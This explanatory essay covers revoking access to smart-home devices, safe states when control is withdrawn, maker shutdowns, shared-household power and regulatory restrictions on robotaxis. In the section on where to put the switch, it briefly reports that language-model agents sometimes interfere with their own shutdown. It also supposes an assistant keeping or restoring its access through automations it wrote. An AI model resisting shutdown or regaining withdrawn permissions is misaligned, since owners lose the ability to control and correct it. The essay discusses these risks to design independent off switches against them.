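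A device can also check a token with the server each time somebody presents it, a method called introspection. The new standard complements introspection rather than replacing it. The standard doesn't cover how the owner's decision to withdraw access reaches the server, so an app that shows "removed" without notifying the server would defeat every step above.

### How long a withdrawn permission lasts

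The revocation delay is the time between the decision to withdraw a permission and the moment the device can no longer use it. Tiloca and colleagues call part of this delay a "vulnerable time window", during which the device hasn't yet learned of the revocation. They treat any access in this window as a security violation, even if the person using the token means no harm.

Suppose a token lasts for a time L and the owner withdraws the permission at a random moment. The time left on the token is then equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so

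average delay = L ÷ 2, and longest delay = L.

If a smart lock relies on 24-hour tokens, a removed user keeps access for 12 more hours on average and 24 at worst. If the lock also checks a revocation list every five minutes, the delay falls to two and a half minutes on average and five at worst, plus the short time the message takes.

| Method | Average delay | Longest delay | If the lock goes offline |
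|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour token, no list | 12 hours | 24 hours | No change, until the token expires |
| 24-hour token, list checked every 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | A removed user keeps access until the token expires |
| 24-hour token, notice of revocation | Seconds | Seconds, if the notice arrives | A removed user keeps access until the token expires |
| 5-minute token, no list | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | Every token holder loses access within 5 minutes |
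| Server asked at each use | Almost none | Almost none | The lock must refuse everyone or trust old tokens |

The last column matters most when choosing between these methods. With a revocation list, a removed user can still use an old token when the connection is broken, by presenting it from a phone at the door over short-range radio. With very short tokens, a broken connection can lock out people who are still welcome, because they can't get new tokens. No setting avoids both problems. A household with a spare key can use short tokens, while one that relies entirely on phones may prefer longer ones.

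The number of messages needed also depends on the device. Checking a list every five minutes takes 288 requests a day, which would drain the battery of a small lock. If the door opens ten times a day, checking with the server at each opening takes only ten requests and leaves almost no delay. A camera that streams video all day has no similar event to trigger a check.

Notices are fast and need few messages, but an attacker on the network could block them without the lock detecting it. Tiloca and colleagues therefore advise devices that receive notices to check the list regularly as well. For the front-door lock, a sensible mixture would be notices, an hourly check, and tokens that last no longer than the household would let a removed user keep access during an outage. Expiry also requires a working clock. If a battery change set the lock's clock back by a day, tokens that had expired within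 the past day could work again.

How much a delay matters depends on who loses the permission. In the earlier table of programs, the assistant acted 60 times a week without asking. At that rate, it would act about four more times during a 12-hour delay. With a list checked every five minutes, it would act during the delay in about one of every 67 revocations. This is a fair estimate for a program that carries on as usual. But a hostile user who expects to be removed and wants to get in will act straight away, so for that user the household should base its estimate on the longest delay.

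Even deleting the token may not be enough, because the server might issue a new one to a device that an intruder has taken over. Tiloca and colleagues say that whoever declares the device compromised should also have the server remove the device from its register and revoke any certificate that proves the device's identity.

### Removed users who could still watch

Janes, Crawford and OConnor (2020), in *Never Ending Story*, tested revoking access to 19 popular cameras and doorbells sold in 2019. They considered a person with no technical skill who uses only the ordinary app, such as a divorced spouse whose former partner has removed them from a shared camera. In each test, one phone was showing live video when the researchers used a second phone to change the password or remove the first phone's user. They then timed how long the video continued.

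| Time until the video stopped | After a password change | After removing a user |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 minute | 5 devices | 3 devices |
| Within 10 minutes | 1 device | 2 devices |
| Still running after 30 minutes | 10 devices | 8 devices |
| Test didn't apply | 3 devices | 6 devices |

Janes and colleagues concluded that 16 of the 19 devices let a removed user keep some access. Three of the 16 cut it off within ten minutes, but on the other 13 the video ran for more than half an hour in at least one test. On four devices, a person with the old password could also still use other app functions, such as viewing earlier recordings or controlling who had access.

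Removed users could keep watching mainly because the makers used two separate sets of servers. One set handled the app and checked who had permission. The other delivered video and accepted tokens that the first had issued earlier. On ten devices, the owner's change reached only the first set, so the removed user lost the controls in the app but could still watch the video until the token expired. If a device checks the token only when a video starts, a stream that is already running continues even after the token expires. Revocation therefore has to close open connections as well as refuse new ones.

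One SmartThings access token in the study lasted 24 hours. Its refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, lasted two years. If a platform cancels the access token but not the refresh token, the delay in ending access could be two years instead of a day.

Twelve of the apps also displayed an incorrect list of the people who shared the device, so an owner could remove somebody, check the list and wrongly believe that the person had lost access. A household can check more reliably by trying the removed account on another phone.

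Ring, which makes doorbells, argued in 2018 that cutting everyone off immediately after a password change would slow down its service. In January 2020 it updated its app so that a password change revoked access. Janes and colleagues found that cameras from Arlo, Blink and D-Link already cut access at once with no noticeable loss of speed. They didn't study users' experience, but three working products are good evidence that Ring at least exaggerated the trade-off.

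Dark Reading's *Security Gaps in IoT Access Control Threaten Devices and Users* describes a later study of how ten companies' cloud services pass access to one another. In one case, a user still controlled a device after their permission was revoked. A rental guest could keep access to a smart lock this way after the host thought they had checked out.

*Codema Attack*, a talk about 14 top-rated devices, traces a similar fault to the number of ways each device can be controlled. A lock might accept commands through its maker's app, a phone company's smart-home system and a speaker, each with its own list of permitted users. These systems generally didn't coordinate, so an owner could remove someone from one list while that person stayed on another.

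Control problems also occur with Matter, a standard that lets devices from different makers work together. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden and Lost Control*, reported a new kind of design flaw in the apps people use to control Matter devices. Nino, Minning and Guan (2026), in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, describe those flaws as weakening users' control and awareness. Their tests found that a skilled visitor with unsupervised access to the equipment could keep control of a Matter home after leaving. The credentials in their tests were valid for more than ten years by default, so waiting for them to expire would do almost nothing. Nino and colleagues recommend that controllers and devices check each other again at regular intervals.

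Nino and colleagues tested only a few products, so they can't say how many are affected. None of these later studies repeats the 2019 test on current cameras, so the figure of 16 out of 19 describes only the devices tested then. But its cause, that several systems keep separate records of who may do what, seems to have persisted.

### What revocation leaves behind

Even instant revocation would stop only future access. If the owner removes a former partner from the porch camera and the video stops within a second, the former partner still has any clips already saved to a phone, and the owner can't delete them.

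Copies held by the maker are easier to reach, though not always easy. Of the 86 products in the 2025 review, 42 had a documented way for users to view, select and delete stored data. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found four apps that let registered users withdraw consent to the privacy policy, which cleared personal information and details of connected devices. In another app, users deleting their account and data had to disconnect their devices from the account separately. No app offered any consent or notification to people without an account, so the courier in the recordings would have no way to withdraw consent or delete data through the app.

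A stored automation can also keep running after the owner withdraws the permission used to create it. For example, if the assistant wrote the hall-lamp rule that unlocks the front door and then lost its permission to unlock, it might still be able to unlock the door by using the lamp to trigger the rule.

A platform could prevent this by recording which program wrote each automation and which permissions the program had at the time. If the program later lost a permission, the platform would suspend any automation that relied on it. Suspending everything the assistant wrote would go too far, since one of those automations might keep the heating on in winter. The platform should show the owner the affected automations and stop the dangerous ones first.

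People can also pass permissions on to others. Nino and colleagues cite a 2026 study of device sharing by Wan and others, which identified nine recurring classes of risk, including uncontrolled re-sharing. If an owner gives access to two people and each passes it on to two more, six people have access, but the owner chose only two of them. If the owner then removes those two, the other four may still have access.

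Removing the whole chain automatically would be safest in most cases, but it could shut out someone the household needs. If an elderly resident gave her carer access, and the owner later deleted the resident's old account to set up a new one, the carer would be locked out. The platform would do better to list everyone who gained access through the old account and let the owner keep the carer. When a house changes owners, the new owner may not know which devices to check. Digital Trends quotes a source who sees "no consistency across the industry with how access is revoked".

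What an assistant has learned is the hardest thing to take back. If the owner withdraws its permission to read the motion sensor, it may still have a note that the house is empty on Tuesday afternoons. The owner can delete the note if the maker displays it. The company may also have trained its model on household recordings. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers without storing each fact separately, and deleting the recordings doesn't undo their effect. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without them, which a company is unlikely to do for one household.

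A household can sometimes make the information a smart object has stored useless by changing the facts. It can change an entry code in a minute, and then it hardly matters whether the object still has the old one. Work schedules are much harder to change, and people can't change their faces. A household should therefore be slowest to grant access to facts it can't change later.

### When switching off does harm

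Switching off a misbehaving lamp or camera is usually safe. Four other examples show why switching off can't be the rule for every device.

An electric lock has to keep strangers out and let residents escape from a fire. If it unlocks whenever it loses power, a burglar can get in by cutting the supply, but if it stays locked on both sides, a trapped resident could die. A door that stays locked from the outside but always opens from the inside with a plain handle solves both problems. The handle must work without electricity, because a fire may have cut the power.

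A boiler that stops on a cold night does no immediate damage. Suppose the house is at 18 degrees, it is −5 outside, and the difference between the two shrinks with a time constant of 40 hours. After t hours without heating, the indoor temperature is

T = −5 + 23 × e^(−t/40).

It reaches freezing after about 61 hours. Pipes in a loft or an outside wall would freeze sooner. So the boiler needs a simple local thermostat that prevents frost, whatever happens to the assistant or the internet connection. But if the owner turned off the boiler because of a gas leak, frost protection would be dangerous. In that case the burner needs to stay fully off, and the household needs a warning to heat the house another way or drain the pipes within a day or two.

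A car on a motorway can't go straight from driving to off. At 30 metres per second, with gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, it needs

30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 metres

and ten seconds to stop. During that time it needs power for the steering, brakes and lights, and more time if it has to reach the side of the road. Instant revocation would be a mistake here. The car should lose its permission to continue the journey immediately, but keep permission to steer and brake until it has stopped somewhere safe.

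An insulin pump that delivers too much insulin can quickly lower a person's blood sugar to a dangerous level, but someone who depends on the pump can become seriously ill within hours if it stops. If the problem is the software that adjusts the dose, the pump should usually fall back to a fixed background dose that a clinician has set. If the person's blood sugar is already low, or the pump itself is faulty, the pump should stop and sound an alarm, and the person needs another way to take insulin.

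A device's safe state is the condition it should enter when it loses its power to act. For these four devices, the definition of that state would have to include at least the following.

| Device | What it does on losing its power to act | What must keep working | How long this is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Stays locked from the outside | Inside handle and outside key | Indefinitely |
| Boiler | Ignores remote commands and heats only to prevent frost; shuts off fully after a gas leak | Frost thermostat and thermal cut-out, unless there is a leak | All winter with frost protection, or a day or two without heat |
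| Car | Slows down and stops away from traffic | Steering, brakes and lights | Only until it has stopped |
| Insulin pump | Gives the fixed dose, or stops if blood sugar is low or the pump is faulty | Alarm, dose limit and manual stop | On the fixed dose, until a clinician can review it; if stopped, only until the person takes insulin another way |

For the boiler and the insulin pump, the right state after control is withdrawn depends on why it was withdrawn. An owner who distrusts the assistant wants the boiler to ignore the assistant's commands, while an owner who smells gas wants no flame at all. A single off button can't do both, so such devices need separate controls for ending outside control and for stopping the machine. Someone also has to decide how the device returns to normal. If the boiler starts obeying the assistant again as soon as the electricity comes back, the assistant's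 control was only paused when the owner meant to revoke it.

A device that only senses may need a safe state too. Rizza and Draetta argue that an elderly person who can live at home because of sensors can't be held responsible if something happens while the sensors are off, because the technology should support a team of carers, not replace them. The safe state for such a sensor has to include a message telling a carer that nobody is monitoring the home, and a carer who will respond.

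### Where to put the switch

Researchers have found that language-model agents sometimes interfere with their own shutdown. The findings don't show that a kitchen assistant would do so, but the household doesn't need to know whether it would, as long as its off switch works without the assistant's cooperation.

The owner should be able to stop the assistant from controlling the door without relying on it to interpret a spoken request. The lock or its server should hold the list of permitted controllers, and the owner should be able to change that list through an account the assistant can't use. The assistant also shouldn't control the smart plug that powers its own speaker, edit the router's rules or write an automation that restores its access. The owner should have a way to find out whether the revocation worked that doesn't depend on the assistant.

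After the owner unplugs the speaker, the company's computers might still send commands to the lock if the assistant's account is linked to the lock's. To prevent this, the owner has to end that link from the lock's side.

Safe states must also work independently of the assistant's software. If that software has to tell the boiler to start frost protection, a fault in it could leave the pipes unprotected when the owner shuts the assistant down. A separate thermostat in the boiler would start the burner without the assistant. Likewise, the inside handle of the front door should move the bolt without relying on software.

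## Who sets and withdraws the limits

People usually describe a limit on a smart object as protection for its user. But a maker that can stop the front-door lock from opening for a burglar can probably also stop it from opening for the residents. The worry rests on four premises:

1. Somebody has to set a limit and be able to change or enforce it.
2. That party can use the same power for purposes other than protection.
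3. The residents depend on the device, so losing it would harm them.
4. The residents can't easily overrule that party or replace the device.

If all four hold, limiting a device protects the residents from the device but puts them in the power of whoever controls the limit. *Do Children Dream of Connected Watches?* (Roux, 2023) uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as any chance of imposing one's own will within a social relationship, even against resistance. By that definition, a maker that could disable a boiler has power over the household even if it never does so.

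The premises don't hold for every device. Nobody can adjust a boiler's thermal cut-out remotely, few people depend on a smart lamp, and a resident with a metal key can override the lock.

### When makers switch devices off

From 2013, Revolv sold a $299 hub that let one app control lights, locks and thermostats from different makers. The hub came with a "lifetime subscription", according to Perzanowski (2016), in *FTC's Revolv investigation*. Nest, the thermostat maker, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016 it announced that existing hubs would stop working on 15 May. In a letter to customers, reproduced by The Next Web, the company said it was putting all its resources into Nest's own platform.

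Nest told Fortune (2016) that owners had 75 days' notice and could discuss compensation case by case. After a public outcry, it offered full refunds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016) investigated and wrote in its closing letter that reasonable customers would not expect the company to make their hubs unusable, and that doing so unilaterally would cause substantial harm they couldn't avoid. The FTC took no action, partly because of the refunds and the "limited number of units sold", which it didn't specify. The refunds didn't cover the work of setting up a house again around a different hub.

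The second case involved solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the kind that household appliances use. In November 2024, some inverters in American homes stopped working and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. Their maker, Deye, said in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and that its contracts forbid US sales of products that lack the required safety certification. Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely and said that only "a few" had shown the message, all in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports cases in all three countries. Neither report includes an independent count.

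EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, said the on-screen messages had referred to exclusivity agreements. Deye had a commercial reason to stop imports that bypassed its American dealer and a safety reason to stop uncertified ones, and the same authorisation check could serve both purposes. According to BornCity, only offline inverters kept working. If the missing certification made the inverters dangerous, the check did nothing about the offline ones, which were just as dangerous. Deye's distinction between an automatic check and remote control matters little to the household, because Deye's rules determined whether the inverter ran in either case.

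On 31 January 2026, Belkin closed the cloud service behind most of its Wemo smart-home products. *Belkin shows tech firms getting too comfortable with bricking customers' stuff* counts 27 affected devices and quotes the company's announcement, which called the decision "difficult" but gave no specific reason. Owners with devices still under warranty might get a partial refund. Devices compatible with Apple's HomeKit or with Thread, a home-networking standard, would keep working through those systems, according to fzone.cz's *Belkin odstavil cloud pro Wemo zařízení, a ty tak nemusejí fungovat*.

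Any maker that can update a device can also disable it, even by accident and even if nobody designed an off switch. In June 2026, Philips released an update for its Hue Bridge Pro, a hub for smart lights, and some hubs stopped responding. The company replaced them free, as Ars Technica's *Firmware update bricks Hue Bridge Pro devices; Philips gives free replacements* (2026) reports.

### Why makers might need a switch

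Remote disabling can deter theft. After people looted shops in several French cities on 17 October 2026, a stolen iPhone displayed a message saying it was locked and being tracked. Yernar Yeleuov, a security engineer quoted in Qazinform's *You bought it, but do you control it?* (2026), considers such locks a strong deterrent because they reduce a stolen device's value. The locks don't work on a phone that stays offline.

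A central service can also fix a security hole before most owners hear about it. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wrote an app to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller. According to Sims (2026), in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, the app also gave him control of about 6,700 devices belonging to other people in 24 countries, including their cameras and floor plans. The same servers controlled several thousand portable power stations, which brought the number of exposed devices to more than 10,000. According to Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026), DJI closed the hole on its own side, so owners didn't have to install anything. The fix is a good argument for central control, but central control had also made it possible for one person to reach all those homes.

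Sometimes a device's maker is the attacker. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) describes a hidden program in Android television boxes. Google attributes the program with high confidence to Videostrong Technology, which made many of the boxes and allegedly sold criminals access to more than 1.3 million devices. If owners deleted the program, it reinstalled itself when the box restarted. Google shut down the servers behind it and banned the company from making certified Android devices. The owners needed a party with power over the maker, but Google could also use that power to exclude makers for commercial reasons.

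Households and governments may judge a central switch differently because it can leave each household's risk unchanged while making all the locks fail together. Suppose 1,000 homes have the same model of lock. If the locks are independent and an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each one in a year, about ten homes a year lose control of their door. If one server controls all the locks and an intruder has a 1% chance of taking it over in a year, each household still faces a 1% risk and the average is still ten homes a year, but all 1,000 homes lose control on the same day, about once a century.

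The two designs pose the same risk to a single household but very different risks to an electricity grid. In 2024, Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* reported weaknesses in platforms run by Solarman and Deye that manage solar plants with a total output of 195 gigawatts, about a fifth of the world's solar power. An intruder who switched off enough inverters at once could cause blackouts even in homes without solar panels.

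Most of the security reasons for giving makers an off switch support a narrower one than they have. If researchers find a flaw in the front-door lock's remote opening, its maker should be able to turn off remote opening, but doesn't need to disable the keypad or stop the motor. Theft is the main exception, and even there Yeleuov says an immobiliser should never stop a moving car.

### One account and two residents

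In the example house, the owner has a login for every device and the other resident has none. The owner can change the entry code while the other resident is out, turn down the heating from work, and check the camera to see when they came home and with whom. The devices' security treats all this as authorised use, and would probably treat the other resident's attempt to stop it as an intrusion.

Roux describes people harassing their partners by turning on speakers and lights during the night. She writes that there are many such cases but gives no figures. She also distinguishes a camera's role as a "sentinel", warning of intruders, from its role as an "informer", when someone uses it to watch the other people who live there. Both uses may rely on the same permission, so a household can't prevent the second just by checking the camera app's permissions.

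According to Roux, watching people gives control over them only if the watcher has adequate information and some means of acting on it, and people who know they are being watched may resist. In the house, the camera supplies the information, and the lock and the heating supply the means. An account that controls all three therefore gives its holder more power over another resident than three separate accounts with different owners would.

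Someone who moves out may still be able to watch the home, since many of the cameras that Janes and colleagues tested kept showing live video to users after they were removed. A resident who leaves and has no login can't remove other users from any of the devices.

When residents disagree, there are several ways to decide who may revoke a permission. Letting the owner decide is simple, but it gives a resident who has no login no protection against the owner. If either resident can revoke any permission, an abusive one could switch off a porch camera that the other relies on for safety. If both have to agree, a camera that one resident objects to will stay on until the other agrees to turn it off.

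Different permissions should have different rules. Filming indoors, locking the door remotely and changing the heating from outside the house all give one resident power over another, so they should need everyone's agreement, and any resident should be able to end them. Protection against outsiders and a smoke alarm's warnings to a neighbour could continue until everyone agrees to stop them. No resident should be able to stop another from getting in, leaving or keeping warm.

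The porch camera is a difficult case because it films both strangers and residents. One compromise would be to let it warn of visitors but store no record of residents' movements, though it would need to recognise the residents to do this.

These rules also require someone to decide who counts as a resident. A platform can't distinguish a lodger from a guest who has stayed for three weeks, or detect that a court has ordered someone to leave. If the platform relies on the account holder for this information, the account holder regains most of the power that the rules were supposed to share.

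### California withdraws Cruise's autonomy

Governments can withdraw autonomy from many devices at once. On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, run cars without a driver. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver. The DMV had therefore withdrawn the cars' autonomy without changing their capabilities.

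The suspension followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car and ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then moved off at about 7 miles per hour and dragged her 20 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023) quotes Cruise's explanation that the car had detected a collision and was trying to pull over. The roadside is normally a safe place for a car to stop, but in this case pulling over made her injuries worse.

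The DMV said that Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video from the start. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds:

- The vehicles were not safe for public operation, judging by their performance.
- The manufacturer had misrepresented information about their safety.
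- Acts or omissions by the manufacturer or its staff made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- The manufacturer was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension for people's safety.

Only the first ground depends directly on how the cars drove. The second concerns the company's honesty, which matters because the regulator relied on the company for much of its evidence. A regulator can't set sensible limits on a device if the maker controls what the regulator knows about it.

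The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. Cruise had five days to appeal, according to *Cruise shuts down self-driving cars due to California safety concerns*, and the DMV told it how to apply for reinstatement. Cruise first said its services in other states would continue. The Los Angeles Times' *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding 'public trust'* (2023) reports that two days later it stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors had already lost $1.9 billion on Cruise that year. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise, though it still uses the technology to assist human drivers.

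In this case the limit mainly protected people who weren't Cruise's customers. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, can't choose whether to trust a driverless car, which is a strong reason to give a public body the power to take such cars off the road. The city had less power than the state. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) explains that the DMV shared jurisdiction with the state's utilities commission, and that the city had asked the commission to require safety standards before allowing more cars.

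### Smaller restrictions since 2025

The DMV was worried about Cruise before the crash. In August 2023, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. But the DMV only had the power to suspend or revoke a permit. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the DMV considered either step too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

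New regulations in April 2026 gave the DMV intermediate options. It can now reduce a company's fleet, restrict when, where, how fast or in what weather its cars operate, or require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it fixed the problem.

The regulations also let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. The company must tell its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the need for faster contact. During the power cut, cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must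 now answer such calls within 30 seconds. But an order to leave may not help a car that has stopped because it can't work out how to cross a junction without traffic lights, so somebody must also be able to move it by hand.

Police officers gained a weaker power in July 2026. Under the rules described in Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), they can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The rules specify no penalty, according to the Assembly's paper.

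The DMV used a narrower restriction against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The cars could still use city streets, and the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

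Waymo had already tried to correct the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. The later incidents suggest that Waymo shouldn't be the only one deciding when its fix is good enough. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the restriction "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and said Waymo would mainly lose airport trips.

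The freeway ban was closer in scope to the danger than the Cruise suspension was. But Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. One regulator's decision can therefore affect people who can't vote in its state, because the company responds across its whole fleet.

A government can also exclude makers it doesn't trust. SunSpec's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has added foreign-produced inverters and advanced robotic devices to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk. An inverter counts as domestic only if it comes from an American factory and American components make up at least 65% of its component costs, rising to 75% in 2029.

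Concern about foreign inverters had grown after reports of undisclosed communication devices in Chinese models. But the sources of those reports named neither the makers nor the number of products, according to PV Tech's *'Rogue' devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe*. A rule about origin also does not regulate the switch that disables an inverter. An American-made inverter that stopped working after a failed authorisation check would satisfy the rule, but its owner would be in the same position as Deye's customers.

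### Dividing the power

Several arrangements could stop one party from deciding alone. How well they work depends on who holds the power.

| Arrangement | A maker ends a service | One resident controls another | A regulator suspends a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local control | The device keeps its local functions | Helps only if every resident can use the controls | Little effect, since the permit is still missing |
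| Two-party approval | Helps if the second party is independent of the maker | Helps unless one resident coerces the other | Could delay an urgent suspension |
| Notice and appeal | Gives owners time to object or find a replacement | Could warn an abuser | Works best as an appeal after the suspension |
| Duty to keep basic functions | Residents keep light, heat and access | Residents keep heat and access | Cars can still stop safely and move out of the way |

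Local control worked for the Wemo owners with HomeKit and for the households whose inverters were offline. But it also means that nobody outside can fix or disable the device in an emergency, so the residents must install updates and notice problems themselves. They also need protection against the maker removing local control later, as Futurehome may have done. The Norwegian company, which had gone bankrupt, put its existing smart-home hub behind a subscription in 2025, saying that the money would secure stable operation. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Bankrupt Futurehome Suddenly Makes Its Smart Home Hub a Subscription Service* (2025) claims that an update removed the hub's local functions.

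Two-party approval makes misuse harder but also slows down legitimate decisions. Suppose each of two residents answers a request within an hour 70% of the time, independently of the other. If either can withdraw a permission, the chance of withdrawing it within the hour is

1 − 0.3² = 91%.

If two people each have an independent 70% chance of agreeing, the chance that both agree is 0.7² = 49%. A household could let either resident suspend a dangerous permission for a day and require both to restore it. A maker could be allowed to block remote commands immediately but need the owner's consent to disable the whole device. Neither arrangement works under coercion, because an abusive resident can stand beside the other resident until they press "approve".

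How much notice owners get should depend on the reason for the decision. Nest had no urgent reason to close Revolv, so 75 days was a reasonable minimum, although the notice gave owners no way to change the outcome. Waiting 75 days to close DJI's security hole would have left thousands of cameras exposed. When the danger is urgent, it makes more sense to act first and hear an appeal soon afterwards, as California did with Cruise. But the owner of a $299 hub can't afford the lawyers that Cruise's parent company, General Motors, can, so a regulator or consumer group would have to bring the case on behalf of many owners.

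A duty to keep basic functions working would help most when owners can't win an appeal. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) and other groups jointly complained to the FTC that tying a device's functions to the maker's servers gives the maker control after the sale and changes what it means to own something. Santucci's *Digressions on Ethics in the Internet of Things* summarises the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven's view that people should be able to opt out of connected devices without retreating to a pre-digital life. This could mean a key and an inside handle for the lock, and a wall dial for the boiler.

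Keeping old devices running creates a security risk. Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* cites reports that Nest thermostats kept sending data to the company's servers after their owners lost remote control of them. Its model law would require companies to set a minimum support period and explain, where possible, how to use a device securely afterwards. A maker that ends its service should also stop collecting the data, since the household no longer gets anything in return.

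The duty would also need an exception for devices that are dangerous to run. If Deye's uncertified inverters could have started fires, making the company keep them running would have been wrong. But if makers could declare their own products dangerous, they could use the exception whenever they wanted to end a service. They should have to show their evidence to a safety regulator, before the shutdown if there is time, or within days afterward if there isn't.
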